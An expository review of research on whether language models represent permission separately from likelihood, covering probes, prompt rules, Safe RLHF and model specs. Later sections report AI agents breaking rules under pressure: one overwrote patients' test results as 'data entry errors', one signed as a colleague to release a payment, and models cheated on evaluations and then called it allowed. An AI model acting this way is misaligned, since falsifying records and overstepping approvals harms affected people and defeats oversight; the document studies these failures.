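In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) studied how people and models tell unlikely events from impossible ones. They wrote 70 items, each with one beginning and four endings. An improbable event is possible but unusual, an impossible one breaks a law of nature, and an inconceivable one makes no sense in any world. The table shows the endings for "chilling a drink using", with people's average responses to all the items in each category.

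| Category | Ending | Sorted as the researchers intended | Likelihood rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People mostly distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones even though they rated the two as equally unlikely, so they must have used something other than likelihood. Permission could also be separate from likelihood, since two acts can be equally unlikely when only one is forbidden.

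For models, the researchers measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives an ending, averaged over its tokens. If a model gave "ice" a probability of 0.2 and "snow" 0.002, the surprisals would be 1.6 and 6.2. In all five neural models, average surprisal rose in the order of the table. A baseline that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories, so the models had learned more than which words occur together. Surprisal varied widely among impossible and inconceivable events, though, while people rated nearly all of them close to zero.

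### Directions for possibility

A sentence's probability also depends on things like word choice, so it is a rough guide to whether the event could happen. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the categories in the models' internal states. They took matched sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh", and read the state at each sentence's final full stop. For each pair of categories, they subtracted the mean state for the second from the mean state for the first, and called the result a modal difference vector. Because matched sentences differ only in their endings, the subtraction removes much of the effect of topic. To classify a new pair of sentences, they assigned the one whose state lay further along the vector to the first category.

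The researchers built the vectors from Hu and colleagues' items and tested them on three other collections of sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction tested. Some of the test sentences were deliberately misleading. For example, a traveller could fund scientific research and a microscope could not, even though "microscope" is more closely related to science. Sentence probability tended to get such pairs wrong, while the vectors classified them reliably. Labelled examples gave the vectors an advantage over sentence probability, but other directions the researchers selected with the same labels did worse overall.

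The vectors worked less well in smaller models, where sentence probability was better at telling probable events from inconceivable ones. The distinctions emerged in a consistent order as models grew, as training went on, and from earlier to later layers. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible, which young children also find hard to tell apart.

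Lepori and colleagues then predicted how many people would call an event possible, once from each sentence's position along three of the vectors and once from the sentence's probability. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
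| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

So a model trained on text can represent whether something could happen separately from how probable the sentence is. The evidence that models use these vectors is weaker. When the researchers steered Gemma-2-2B towards impossible events, it completed the sentence "Someone fed the child with a" with "new song" and "snake" instead of the usual "spoon". The steered text became less probable under the original model in the expected order, from improbable to inconceivable. But any large disturbance makes text less probable, and the researchers report no comparison with random directions. The vector for inconceivable events may also be the longest, in which case it disturbed the model most.

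### Where a forbidden act would fall

None of the four categories covers acts that are possible but forbidden, and no study seems to have added a category for them to the vectors. For example, eating a colleague's chocolate bar while she is out of the room is possible, fairly common and wrong. Nobody knows whether a model represents such an act like an ordinary event, an unusual one or an impossible one.

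*Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) found that adults often treat immoral and irrational acts as impossible by default. As Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) describes the experiment, participants read about someone with a problem and judged whether various solutions were possible. Half had to answer within 1.5 seconds and half had to wait at least that long. With time to reflect, they called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, and under time pressure as many as half. A summary of the research, TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*, gives a figure of almost 40% under time pressure, perhaps because it also counts irrational acts. *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019) replicated the effect in a preregistered study.

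A follow-up experiment, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, also found the reverse confusion. People in a hurry were more likely to judge improbable, irrational and impossible acts impermissible. They also distinguished less between moral questions, such as whether an act was morally acceptable and whether someone should do it. For immoral acts, the answers to five such questions had an average correlation of 0.83 when people answered quickly and 0.23 when they took their time. People in a hurry, then, barely distinguish what is allowed from what is advisable, although they can when they have time to reflect.

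If a model represents forbidden acts as improbable, a story or conversation in which everyone commits them could make them seem allowed. If it represents them as impossible, the rule might work more like a hard constraint, because the act would seldom come up as an option. Cushman suggests that treating forbidden acts as impossible helps people behave well, since an act may become tempting once they admit it is possible. But impossible things often happen in fiction, so role-play might remove this protection. A separate direction for forbidden acts would be the best evidence that models represent permission itself.

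The follow-up's 240 actions would be a good starting point for finding out. In one scenario, Emily realises that the cake she baked for her son's class contains nuts, and one child is allergic. She could lie that the cake is nut-free, which is immoral, or find a nut-free cake in the house, which is improbable. People rated the immoral actions almost as improbable as the improbable ones, so comparing the two groups changes whether the act is acceptable while keeping its likelihood nearly constant. Researchers would also need common forbidden acts, like speeding, and rules with no moral content, like the airline's ban on discussing the weather.

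### From the average towards the ideal

Even if a model represents likelihood and value separately, they may mix when it produces an answer. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* with an invented hobby called glubbing. They gave GPT-4 the glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, with a grade from A+ to D− for each number. They asked the model to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours" and, separately, to give the average. They repeated this 100 times for each way of grading.

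| Which hours got the best grades | Average the model reported | Mean of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Low | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Middle | 45.01 | 44.95 |

The model got the average right in every case, but its samples shifted towards the better grades. When the grades were missing or random, the samples did not differ significantly from the original numbers. The shift was nearly five times as large downwards as upwards, which a simple pull towards the best grade does not explain. The request was also ambiguous, since someone shown a list of grades and asked to pick a number might reasonably pick one with a good grade.

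The researchers then asked about 500 real quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. For each, they obtained the model's average *A*, its ideal *I* and a sample *S*, and calculated

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

which is positive when the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. With an average of 4 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 3, α is 1. In GPT-4, α was positive for 304 of the 444 usable quantities, or 68%.

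These results are less convincing than the glubbing experiment, because many of the quantities probably have lopsided distributions. If most people tell few lies and a few people tell very many, a typical person tells fewer than the average. An accurate sample would then usually fall below the average, on the same side as the ideal, even if the ideal had no influence. The researchers also list 40 similar quantities from a study of people, and for 33 of these, people's ideal was below their average. This explanation does not apply to the glubbing experiment, because its hours came from a symmetrical distribution.

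The tendency appears before assistant training and seems to grow with it. The share of samples on the ideal side was 73% in the original Llama-3-70B and 78% in the assistant version. Some of the other shares may be copying errors, because three pairs of models from different companies have identical values.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces poor sampling to training models to follow instructions, which leaves them unable to reproduce the spread of a distribution. That inability could exaggerate a shift, but would not by itself make the samples follow the grades.

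This result, like the shared axis for good and true, is evidence that models mix value with fact, but it doesn't concern permission. A low grade makes a number undesirable without forbidding it. Suppose the prompt instead stated a rule against glubbing for more than 60 hours, and the list still included people who broke it. A model that copied the data would put about 16% of its samples above 60. A model that treated the rule as a hard constraint and simply left those values out would put none there, and its average would fall to 40.7. A model that shifted the whole curve down to the same average would still put 10% above 60. Sivaprasad and colleagues mainly report the average, which alone could not distinguish the last two models.

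### Predicting what people do after learning what they approve of

Assistant training rewards replies that people approve of, but people don't always act in ways they approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models, trained only to predict text, with their aligned versions, which also had assistant training. They showed each model the history of a game up to a person's decision and recorded the probabilities it gave to the options, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They measured how well those probabilities correlated with 10,050 real decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

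| Decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the longer games, the base models still won about five times as often when both versions received the same plain text, so their advantage did not come from the prompt format. It depended on the players having a history. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that people who have dealt with each other retaliate, return favours and bluff, and that assistant training makes models expect less of this.

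"Normative" here can mean either behaviour that people approve of, such as cooperation, or the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In one-round games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to equilibrium than the base models', with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28. But the equilibrium in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is to betray the other player, which raters would be unlikely to reward. Neither meaning is the same as permission, because the rules of these games allow every option, including retaliation.

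The paper also gives a formula that shows how assistant training can combine likelihood with approval. If developers reward a model for good replies while penalising it for moving away from the base model, the best result the training can reach is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the base model's probability for a reply *x*, r(x) is the reward, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the base. Suppose the base model is nine times as likely to answer a harmful request as to refuse it, and refusing earns 5β more reward. Training divides those odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the model answers about 6% of the time. Now suppose that a different prompt makes an answer 999 times as likely as a refusal in the base model, and the difference in reward stays the same. The trained model would answer 87% of the time.

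A rule learned in this way is a penalty that lowers the probability of a forbidden reply, but no finite reward can reduce that probability to zero. The example resembles the attacks that Kwon studied, where changing the opening made a harmful reply likely. But the formula describes only the model's output. Lepori and colleagues' vectors identified impossible events even where sentence probability was misleading, so a model could likewise represent a reply as forbidden while giving it a high probability.

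## Following rules stated in the prompt

Suppose a shop's chat assistant has the rule "Never discuss refunds" in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A customer asks whether she can return some boots. Answering her is forbidden only because of the rule. Researchers can run the same conversation with a rule about gift cards instead. If the model's internal states or reply differ, neither harm nor the usual likelihood of the answer can explain the difference.

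If the assistant explains the refund policy anyway, it may have failed in any of at least three ways, and two simple checks help tell them apart.

| Why the assistant broke the rule | Agrees, when asked, that the rule covers the boots | Obeys after a reminder of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| It never represented the rule as covering the boots | No | Only if the reminder mentions returns |
| It did, but the pull towards a helpful answer outweighed the rule | Yes | Often not |
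| It lost the rule over a long conversation | Yes, because the question brings the rule back | Yes |

The first check can't show whether a rule was outweighed or lost, because a model may retrieve the rule only when someone asks about it.

### Working out what a rule forbids

A model can't reliably follow a rule unless it can tell what would break that rule. Psychologists test this ability in people with Peter Wason's selection task. One version gives the rule "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves" and four cards reading "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". Each card has the other half of the situation on its back, and people must turn over only the cards that could reveal a violation, which are "blood" and "no gloves". People do much worse when the rule is arbitrary, such as one linking odd numbers to capital letters, and fewer than 10% usually get that version right.

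*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki et al., 2026) tested nine open models on 80 problems about obligations or prohibitions and 80 about arbitrary patterns. Every model did better on the problems about obligations or prohibitions, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. With no worked examples, gpt-oss-120b solved all of these problems and 70% of the others.

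This gap need not mean that models have a special ability to reason about rules. Only the obligations described sensible situations, so familiar content could explain the gap. Words like "must" could also explain it, because they strongly affect how models label sentences. Testing models on sensible patterns ("If blood is spilled, the nurse wears gloves") and arbitrary obligations ("If the number is odd, the letter must be a capital") would separate these explanations.

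The models' errors are more informative about prohibitions. Several models tended to choose cards that matched the rule's words and to overlook "not". On the obligation problems, Llama-3.3-70B always chose the card showing a breach when the rule forbade what was on the card, but did so only 47.5% of the time when the card showed that something required was missing. A rule such as "Never discuss refunds" should therefore be easy to check, because a breach contains what the rule names.

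### What instruction-following probes predict

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (*Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, 2024) found a direction in the internal states of small models from 2023 and 2024 that predicts, before the model replies, whether it will follow an instruction. The direction predicted compliance on new tasks too, but was close to chance on new types of instruction. For example, a direction learned from instructions to include a keyword might still work when the task changes from writing an essay to writing an email, but couldn't be relied on for instructions that set a word limit.

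Steering along the direction raised compliance by only about 2 to 6 percentage points, though it did better than random changes. The direction was more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. It therefore seems to measure whether the model handles a certain wording well, more than it represents the rule.

Behaviour also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that scores on IFEval, a test of formatting instructions, can fall by up to 61.8% when someone rephrases or reorders the prompt. A companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that a model's internal states gave somewhat better estimates of its compliance than other methods did, but were still inadequate in more complex cases.

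In a later study, *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. The eight models tested followed each instruction at least 94% of the time when it was given alone. When the instructions conflicted, the rate at which models followed the system prompt ranged from 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

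Order could explain some of this. The user's message comes second, and *ConInstruct* (2025) found that when two constraints in one instruction conflict, models are more likely to satisfy the later one. To control for order, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the earlier instruction 29 points less often when it came from the system prompt than when it came from the user, while Gemma-4-31B followed it 45 points more often. So only some models treat the operator's instructions as having more authority than the user's.

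A probe on Llama's states just before the reply predicted with 97% accuracy which side's instruction Llama would follow. A classifier given only which instructions conflicted, how the prompt framed them and which side gave each one reached 80%. The true gap is probably smaller than 17 points, because this classifier could only add the separate effects of these factors. For example, if Llama preferred prose whoever asked for it, it would follow the system exactly when the system asked for prose. Predicting that requires combining two factors, the pair of instructions and which side gave each one.

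The steering results are also ambiguous. On four of the conflicts, steering increased obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%, counting only coherent replies. For bulleted against numbered lists, and for two ways of opening a reply, it worked whichever of the two instructions was in the system prompt, as expected if the direction represents whose instruction wins. For JSON against prose and past against present tense, it worked with one instruction in the system prompt but almost never with the other, so in those cases it may have pushed Llama towards a particular style.

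The vector that steered best was the average of four probes, one for each conflict. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised obedience to only 16%, another case where the best direction for reading a property was not the best for changing it.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues can read the outcome of the conflict from their probes. Llama must contain some trace of that outcome just before it replies, whether or not it represents the system prompt as binding. A signal for the rule itself would stay high even in conversations where the shop assistant goes on to explain the refund policy. None of these probes passes that test. They do show that something other than harm can determine whether the model obeys, since the instructions concerned only format and style.

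### When the rule names what it forbids

Prohibitions have a peculiar problem, which is that stating one usually means mentioning the forbidden thing. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested whether this backfires in Qwen2.5-7B. The study used 2,500 prompts with an expected one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___", and told the model not to use that word. Let P₀ be the probability that the model gives the word without the prohibition. The rate of violations rose with P₀ roughly as

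P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This gives 5% for a word the model would never have said and 45% for one it was certain to say. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

These figures don't fit a fixed penalty, which would divide the odds of the word by the same amount every time. A penalty that cut a probability of 95% to 44%, the violation rate for the most likely words, would cut a probability of 10% to about 0.5%. But the model broke the rule in 5% of its answers when P₀ was below 0.2.

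Naming the word explains much of the excess. In 62 of the 1,004 prompts with a low P₀, the model's most likely answer under the prohibition contained the forbidden word, and in those cases the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. These increases cancelled the small reductions in the other low-P₀ prompts, so on average the prohibition did not make these unlikely words less likely. Across all prompts, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it lowered the probability noticeably but not enough to keep the word out of the answer, and in the remaining failures the probability changed little.

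The model succeeds or fails at suppressing the forbidden word in the last six of its 28 layers. Before then, the word has almost no probability in either case. In the final layer, for words the model was likely to say, the feed-forward module raised the word's logit (the score that the model turns into a probability) by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The model attended more to the word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so overlooking "Do not" cannot be the cause of the failures.

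Rana then replaced the model's late states with those from the same prompt without the prohibition. This raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures. So in failures, the prohibition had changed the late states in a way that made the forbidden word more likely. This effect is less common than these results suggest, because the experiment sampled likely and unlikely words equally, whereas most failures involved likely words.

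The rule in this task was also unusually hard to follow. When "Paris" is the only correct answer and the model must give exactly one word, it cannot answer correctly without breaking the rule. The shop assistant can follow its rule more easily because it can send the customer to the returns desk.

When replies are less constrained, models can avoid a word completely. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told not to mention a concept never named it, while models without that instruction named it in about 10% of texts. The texts written under the prohibition still shifted slightly towards the concept in meaning. When the prohibition only hinted at the concept, the shift in similarity was 0.012, with an interval that barely excluded zero. This is weak evidence that a rule against a subject may be a little harder to follow than a rule against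 a word.

### Breaking a rule after writing it down

The conflict is stronger for agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, because following a rule can mean leaving the task unfinished. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios with this conflict. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model called the other 25 patients' test results "data entry errors" and overwrote them. Across 12 models, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

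When the models were shown their own runs again and asked to judge them, they rated 61 to 96% of their violations as unethical. So they could recognise violations as wrong, though perhaps only when judging was the task. Context also affected how often models manipulated data. In two scenarios with nearly the same statistical test, they did so in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

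Falsifying medical records is harmful as well as forbidden, so these scenarios don't isolate permission. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating it. In many of its 97 scenarios, a required approval is missing. For example, a research grant payment needs two signatures and has only one. Paying it might hurt nobody, but the agent isn't allowed to. The researchers put the same rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also varied the pressure to finish. Under pressure, the agent was instructed in the prompt not to stop until the work was done, and software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table gives average violation rates for 12 open models.

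| Where the agent found the rule | Without pressure to finish | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Agents seldom broke rules because they had missed them. Of 1,016 violations of document rules under pressure, 98.3% came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In a smaller sample, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting in 87 of 98 cases. Agents usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal. The researchers drew this sample only from tasks on which the same model had complied without pressure, so these agents were probably more aware of the rule than most violators. That selection also makes the sample good evidence that pressure can outweigh a rule.

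How closely a model follows a rule depends on who states it. When a document stated the rule for the grant payment, Gemma 4 12B first tried to sign as an authorised colleague, then released the money through a procedure meant only for payments that the bank had returned. When the user stated the rule, the same model refused to pay through all six attempts to restart it. Part of the difference may be that the document's rule was harder to apply, because the agent had to connect a general requirement to a missing signature shown by another tool. The user's instruction already made that connection.

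The models also differed greatly. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Li and colleagues found a similar spread among leading companies' models. Claude Opus 4.7 committed violations in none of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 21.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8%. Evidently, an agent can be capable without breaking rules often.

Some violations are harder to classify. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on hacking exercises tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some questioned in their reasoning whether a step would be cheating, then took it. When AISI asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. According to The Decoder's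 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before taking them, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

A model that decides its case is an exception to a rule represents the rule, but doesn't represent its own act as breaking it. As with steered preferences, a strong goal could outweigh the rule directly or make an excuse seem more convincing. What the model writes can't show which happened, because it may have made the decision before it came up with the excuse. It would help to measure how strongly the model internally represents "this is forbidden" just before it acts. That measurement should stay high if the goal outweighs the rule and fall if the model has convinced itself that an exception applies.

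### Losing a rule in a long conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models stop following rules even without pressure to break them. Models read eight formatting rules early in a software debugging session and then continued the work for up to 25 turns. Some rules required things, such as including an incident number in every reply, and others forbade things, such as using bullet points. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the incident number appeared every time. Two of the other three models with detailed results showed the same pattern. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

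Gamage's explanation is that the rules receive less attention as text accumulates, and failures did follow the amount of text more closely than the number of turns. But that alone doesn't explain why the model followed requirements more reliably than bans, since all eight rules were in the same file. A simpler explanation may be that obeying a requirement puts a visible example in every reply. By turn 16, the conversation contains many replies with the incident number, and the model only has to continue the pattern. Obeying a ban on bullet points leaves a less noticeable example, and each lapse gives the model an example of breaking the rule. Deleting the model's earlier replies, or replacing them with ones that break a requirement, would test this.

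The shop's rule about refunds is also a prohibition, so compliance with it may fall too. But the ban Gamage tested was on bullet points, which models habitually use and are especially likely to use when asked for a detailed report, as they were in the final request. Nobody has shown that compliance with a ban on a subject falls at the same rate. Gamage also didn't ask the models to restate the rules, so compliance could have fallen either because the models had lost the ban or because the habit outweighed it.

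In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models write research proposals from briefs with fixed requirements, such as a budget, and then asked them to make the proposals more novel or to add another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also asked the model to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation. Once Kruthof had corrected for answers cut off by a length limit, every model could restate the brief in every run with these revision requests, but the final proposals often departed from it.

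How often models fail to satisfy requirements they have restated correctly depends heavily on the judge. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored the runs, the share that failed at least one such requirement ranged from 7.9% (GPT-5.4) to 93.4% (Llama-3.3-70B). When GPT-5.4 scored them, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the failures Opus found stretched a requirement rather than plainly breaking it. Human raters found outright violations in 7.7% of proposals written in one turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure, so the effect is real but smaller than the highest model-scored figures.

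Correct restatement shows that the model could still read the brief. It doesn't show that the model consulted the brief while writing, because the text was still in the conversation for it to copy. Kruthof's other condition, in which the models had to review the brief after the second and fourth turns under the same pressure, is closer to the reminder check. Reviewing the brief reduced failures in some models but not in others. The models that improved had probably stopped consulting the brief as they revised. The others were probably still taking its requirements into account but gave more weight to the request for something new.

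## What would make rules hold

A developer who wants a model to keep its rules has to decide what should happen when breaking one would be very useful. The model can weigh the violation against the benefits, or it can exclude the forbidden option from the comparison.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Suppose a model assigns a value of 5 to an allowed option and 8 to a forbidden one. A penalty of 4 lowers the forbidden option to 4, so the model chooses the allowed one and the rule holds. If the forbidden option's value rises to 12, the penalty only lowers it to 8, and the model breaks the rule. A hard constraint removes the forbidden option before the model compares anything, so its value makes no difference.

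| Value of the forbidden option | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 100 | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Rule holds (4 against 5) | Rule holds | Rule holds |
| 12 | Rule fails (8 against 5) | Rule holds | Rule holds |
| 110 | Rule fails | Rule fails (10 against 5) | Rule holds |

This suggests testing whether a large enough benefit can make a model break a rule. Researchers could give a model the airline's ban on discussing the weather and have customers offer better and better reasons for an exception, from curiosity about fog to a wedding they might miss. If violations become more common as the reasons improve, the rule probably acts as a penalty. The reason that makes the model break the rule half the time gives a rough measure of the penalty's size. The studies of agents under pressure compared only two levels of pressure, so they show that models break some rules under pressure, but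 not how the rate of violations depends on what is at stake.

A model that never breaks the rule might have a hard constraint or a penalty larger than any benefit in the test. In the table, a penalty of 100 and a constraint produce the same choices until the forbidden option is worth more than 105. The test can therefore rule out a hard constraint but can't prove that there is one.

A good reason may instead change what the model thinks the rule covers, as with steered preferences and agents' excuses. If a customer writes that hail is about to hit her car, a model with a hard constraint against discussing the weather might decide that the constraint doesn't apply and answer her. Its behaviour would look the same as if the rule were a penalty that the benefit outweighed. The judgement that triggers a constraint therefore needs protection too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public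 guide to how its models should behave, tries to protect it by telling models not to let a user's message affect how they interpret higher-ranking rules, even if the message claims that thousands of people will otherwise die.

### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If people give only one overall preference, the reward model has to combine helpfulness and harm in a single score.

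For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. People agreed more often on the separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for harmlessness) than on a single overall preference (61.7%). The researchers then trained a reward model *R* on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model *C* on the harmlessness data. *C* is meant to be positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones.

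Their original goal was to maximise *R* while keeping *C* at or below zero for every reply, which would be a hard constraint. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible replies, they settled for a limit on the average:

average of C + d ≤ 0

where *d* sets how strict the limit is. An average lets harmless replies make up for harmful ones. With *d* = 0, nine replies that cost −1 each and one that costs 8 have an average of −0.1, which is within the limit.

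To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrangian, a standard way of turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J(R) + λ · J(C)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J(R) is the average reward, J(C) is the average cost plus *d*, and the multiplier λ is the price of harm. Training alternates between improving the model at the current price and adjusting the price. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle more than text, gives the adjustment as

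ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · J(C)

With λ = 1 and a step size α of 0.1, a J(C) of 0.5 raises λ to about 1.05, and a J(C) of −0.5 lowers it to about 0.95. The penalty for harm grows while the model exceeds the limit and shrinks once the model is within it.

At any given moment, though, λ is finite, and each reply in effect earns *R* − λ*C*. With λ = 4, a forbidden reply with a reward of 12 and a cost of 1 earns 8, more than an allowed reply that earns 5, as in the opening example. Dai and colleagues describe the result as adding a penalty term to the helpfulness objective. Training adjusts λ according to the average cost, so one rare request for which a forbidden reply has a very high reward would hardly change it.

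A finite penalty can work as a constraint if the benefit of breaking a rule has a known limit. If the best allowed reply were worth 5 and no forbidden reply were worth more than 12, any penalty above 7 would be enough. But a developer can't learn that limit from comparisons of ordinary chat replies, and an agent may later encounter much larger rewards for breaking a rule. The penalty λ won't offset those rewards, because it was part of the training procedure and not of the finished model.

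The method worked well as training. After three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, the share of harmful replies on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people rated the replies as more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier. Some of the fall in harm probably came from better training prompts, since the researchers added successful attacks to them from the second round onwards, and part of the test came from the same attack-writing exercises. The remaining 2.45% is unsurprising, because a limit on average harm permits some harmful replies.

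Later methods change the constraint in different ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of them. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which could catch a single very harmful reply that an average would hide. The paper's own method trades reward against cost as the model generates its reply, without changing the model's weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty.

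### Why separate training signals may not stay separate

Safe RLHF scores helpfulness with a reward model and harm with a separate cost model, but it trains the language model on a combined score, the reward minus λ times the cost. With λ = 4, a harmless reply with a reward of 5 and a cost of 0 gets the same combined score as a harmful reply with a reward of 9 and a cost of 1, so training favours them equally. Their scores would differ at other values of λ, but training still wouldn't require the model to track harm and helpfulness separately. The model could instead learn a single signal for how well a reply will score and rely on that alone.

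A model trained with separate signals for harm and preference could also learn to represent the two separately. Zhao and colleagues found distinct signals for harm and refusal inside ordinary chat models, which shows that a model doesn't need this training to have them. Dai and colleagues measured only replies, so their results don't show whether separate training signals produce separate internal ones. They also trained a comparison model on overall preferences between replies from the same first round. Researchers could use a crossed design to look for separate harm and preference directions in both models. If only the model with separate training signals had them, developers would have a reason to train models with separate signals.

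### Rules in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish in writing between flexible and fixed rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. A hard rule prohibits helping someone make a bomb, while a user who asks the model to roast them overrides a default against abuse.

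"Hard" in this sense refers to who has the authority to lift a rule. The 2025 version ranks instructions at five levels, from root rules at the top to easily changed guidelines at the bottom. The airline's ban on discussing the weather would be a developer instruction, so a passenger can't lift it, but the airline can delete it at any time. Who can lift a rule is separate from whether a large benefit can outweigh it, so a rule could hold against every argument a customer makes and still be easy for the airline to change.

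Under the 2025 version, the model should do nothing when two root rules conflict, so it doesn't have to weigh one absolute rule against another. This usually works because most root rules are prohibitions, which a model can't break by doing nothing.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. But one rule, on controlling side effects such as deleted files, moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

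Minimising harm is one of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. The boundaries are constraints, while the consequences are weighed. A model that learned "minimise harm" as a single quantity to reduce would treat crossing a boundary as a penalty to be weighed along with the other consequences.

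Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors for the model to weigh, though it also includes some things that Claude should never do. Anthropic calls these "hard constraints" and reserves them for especially high-stakes behaviour. It reasons that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the latest update widened the difference.

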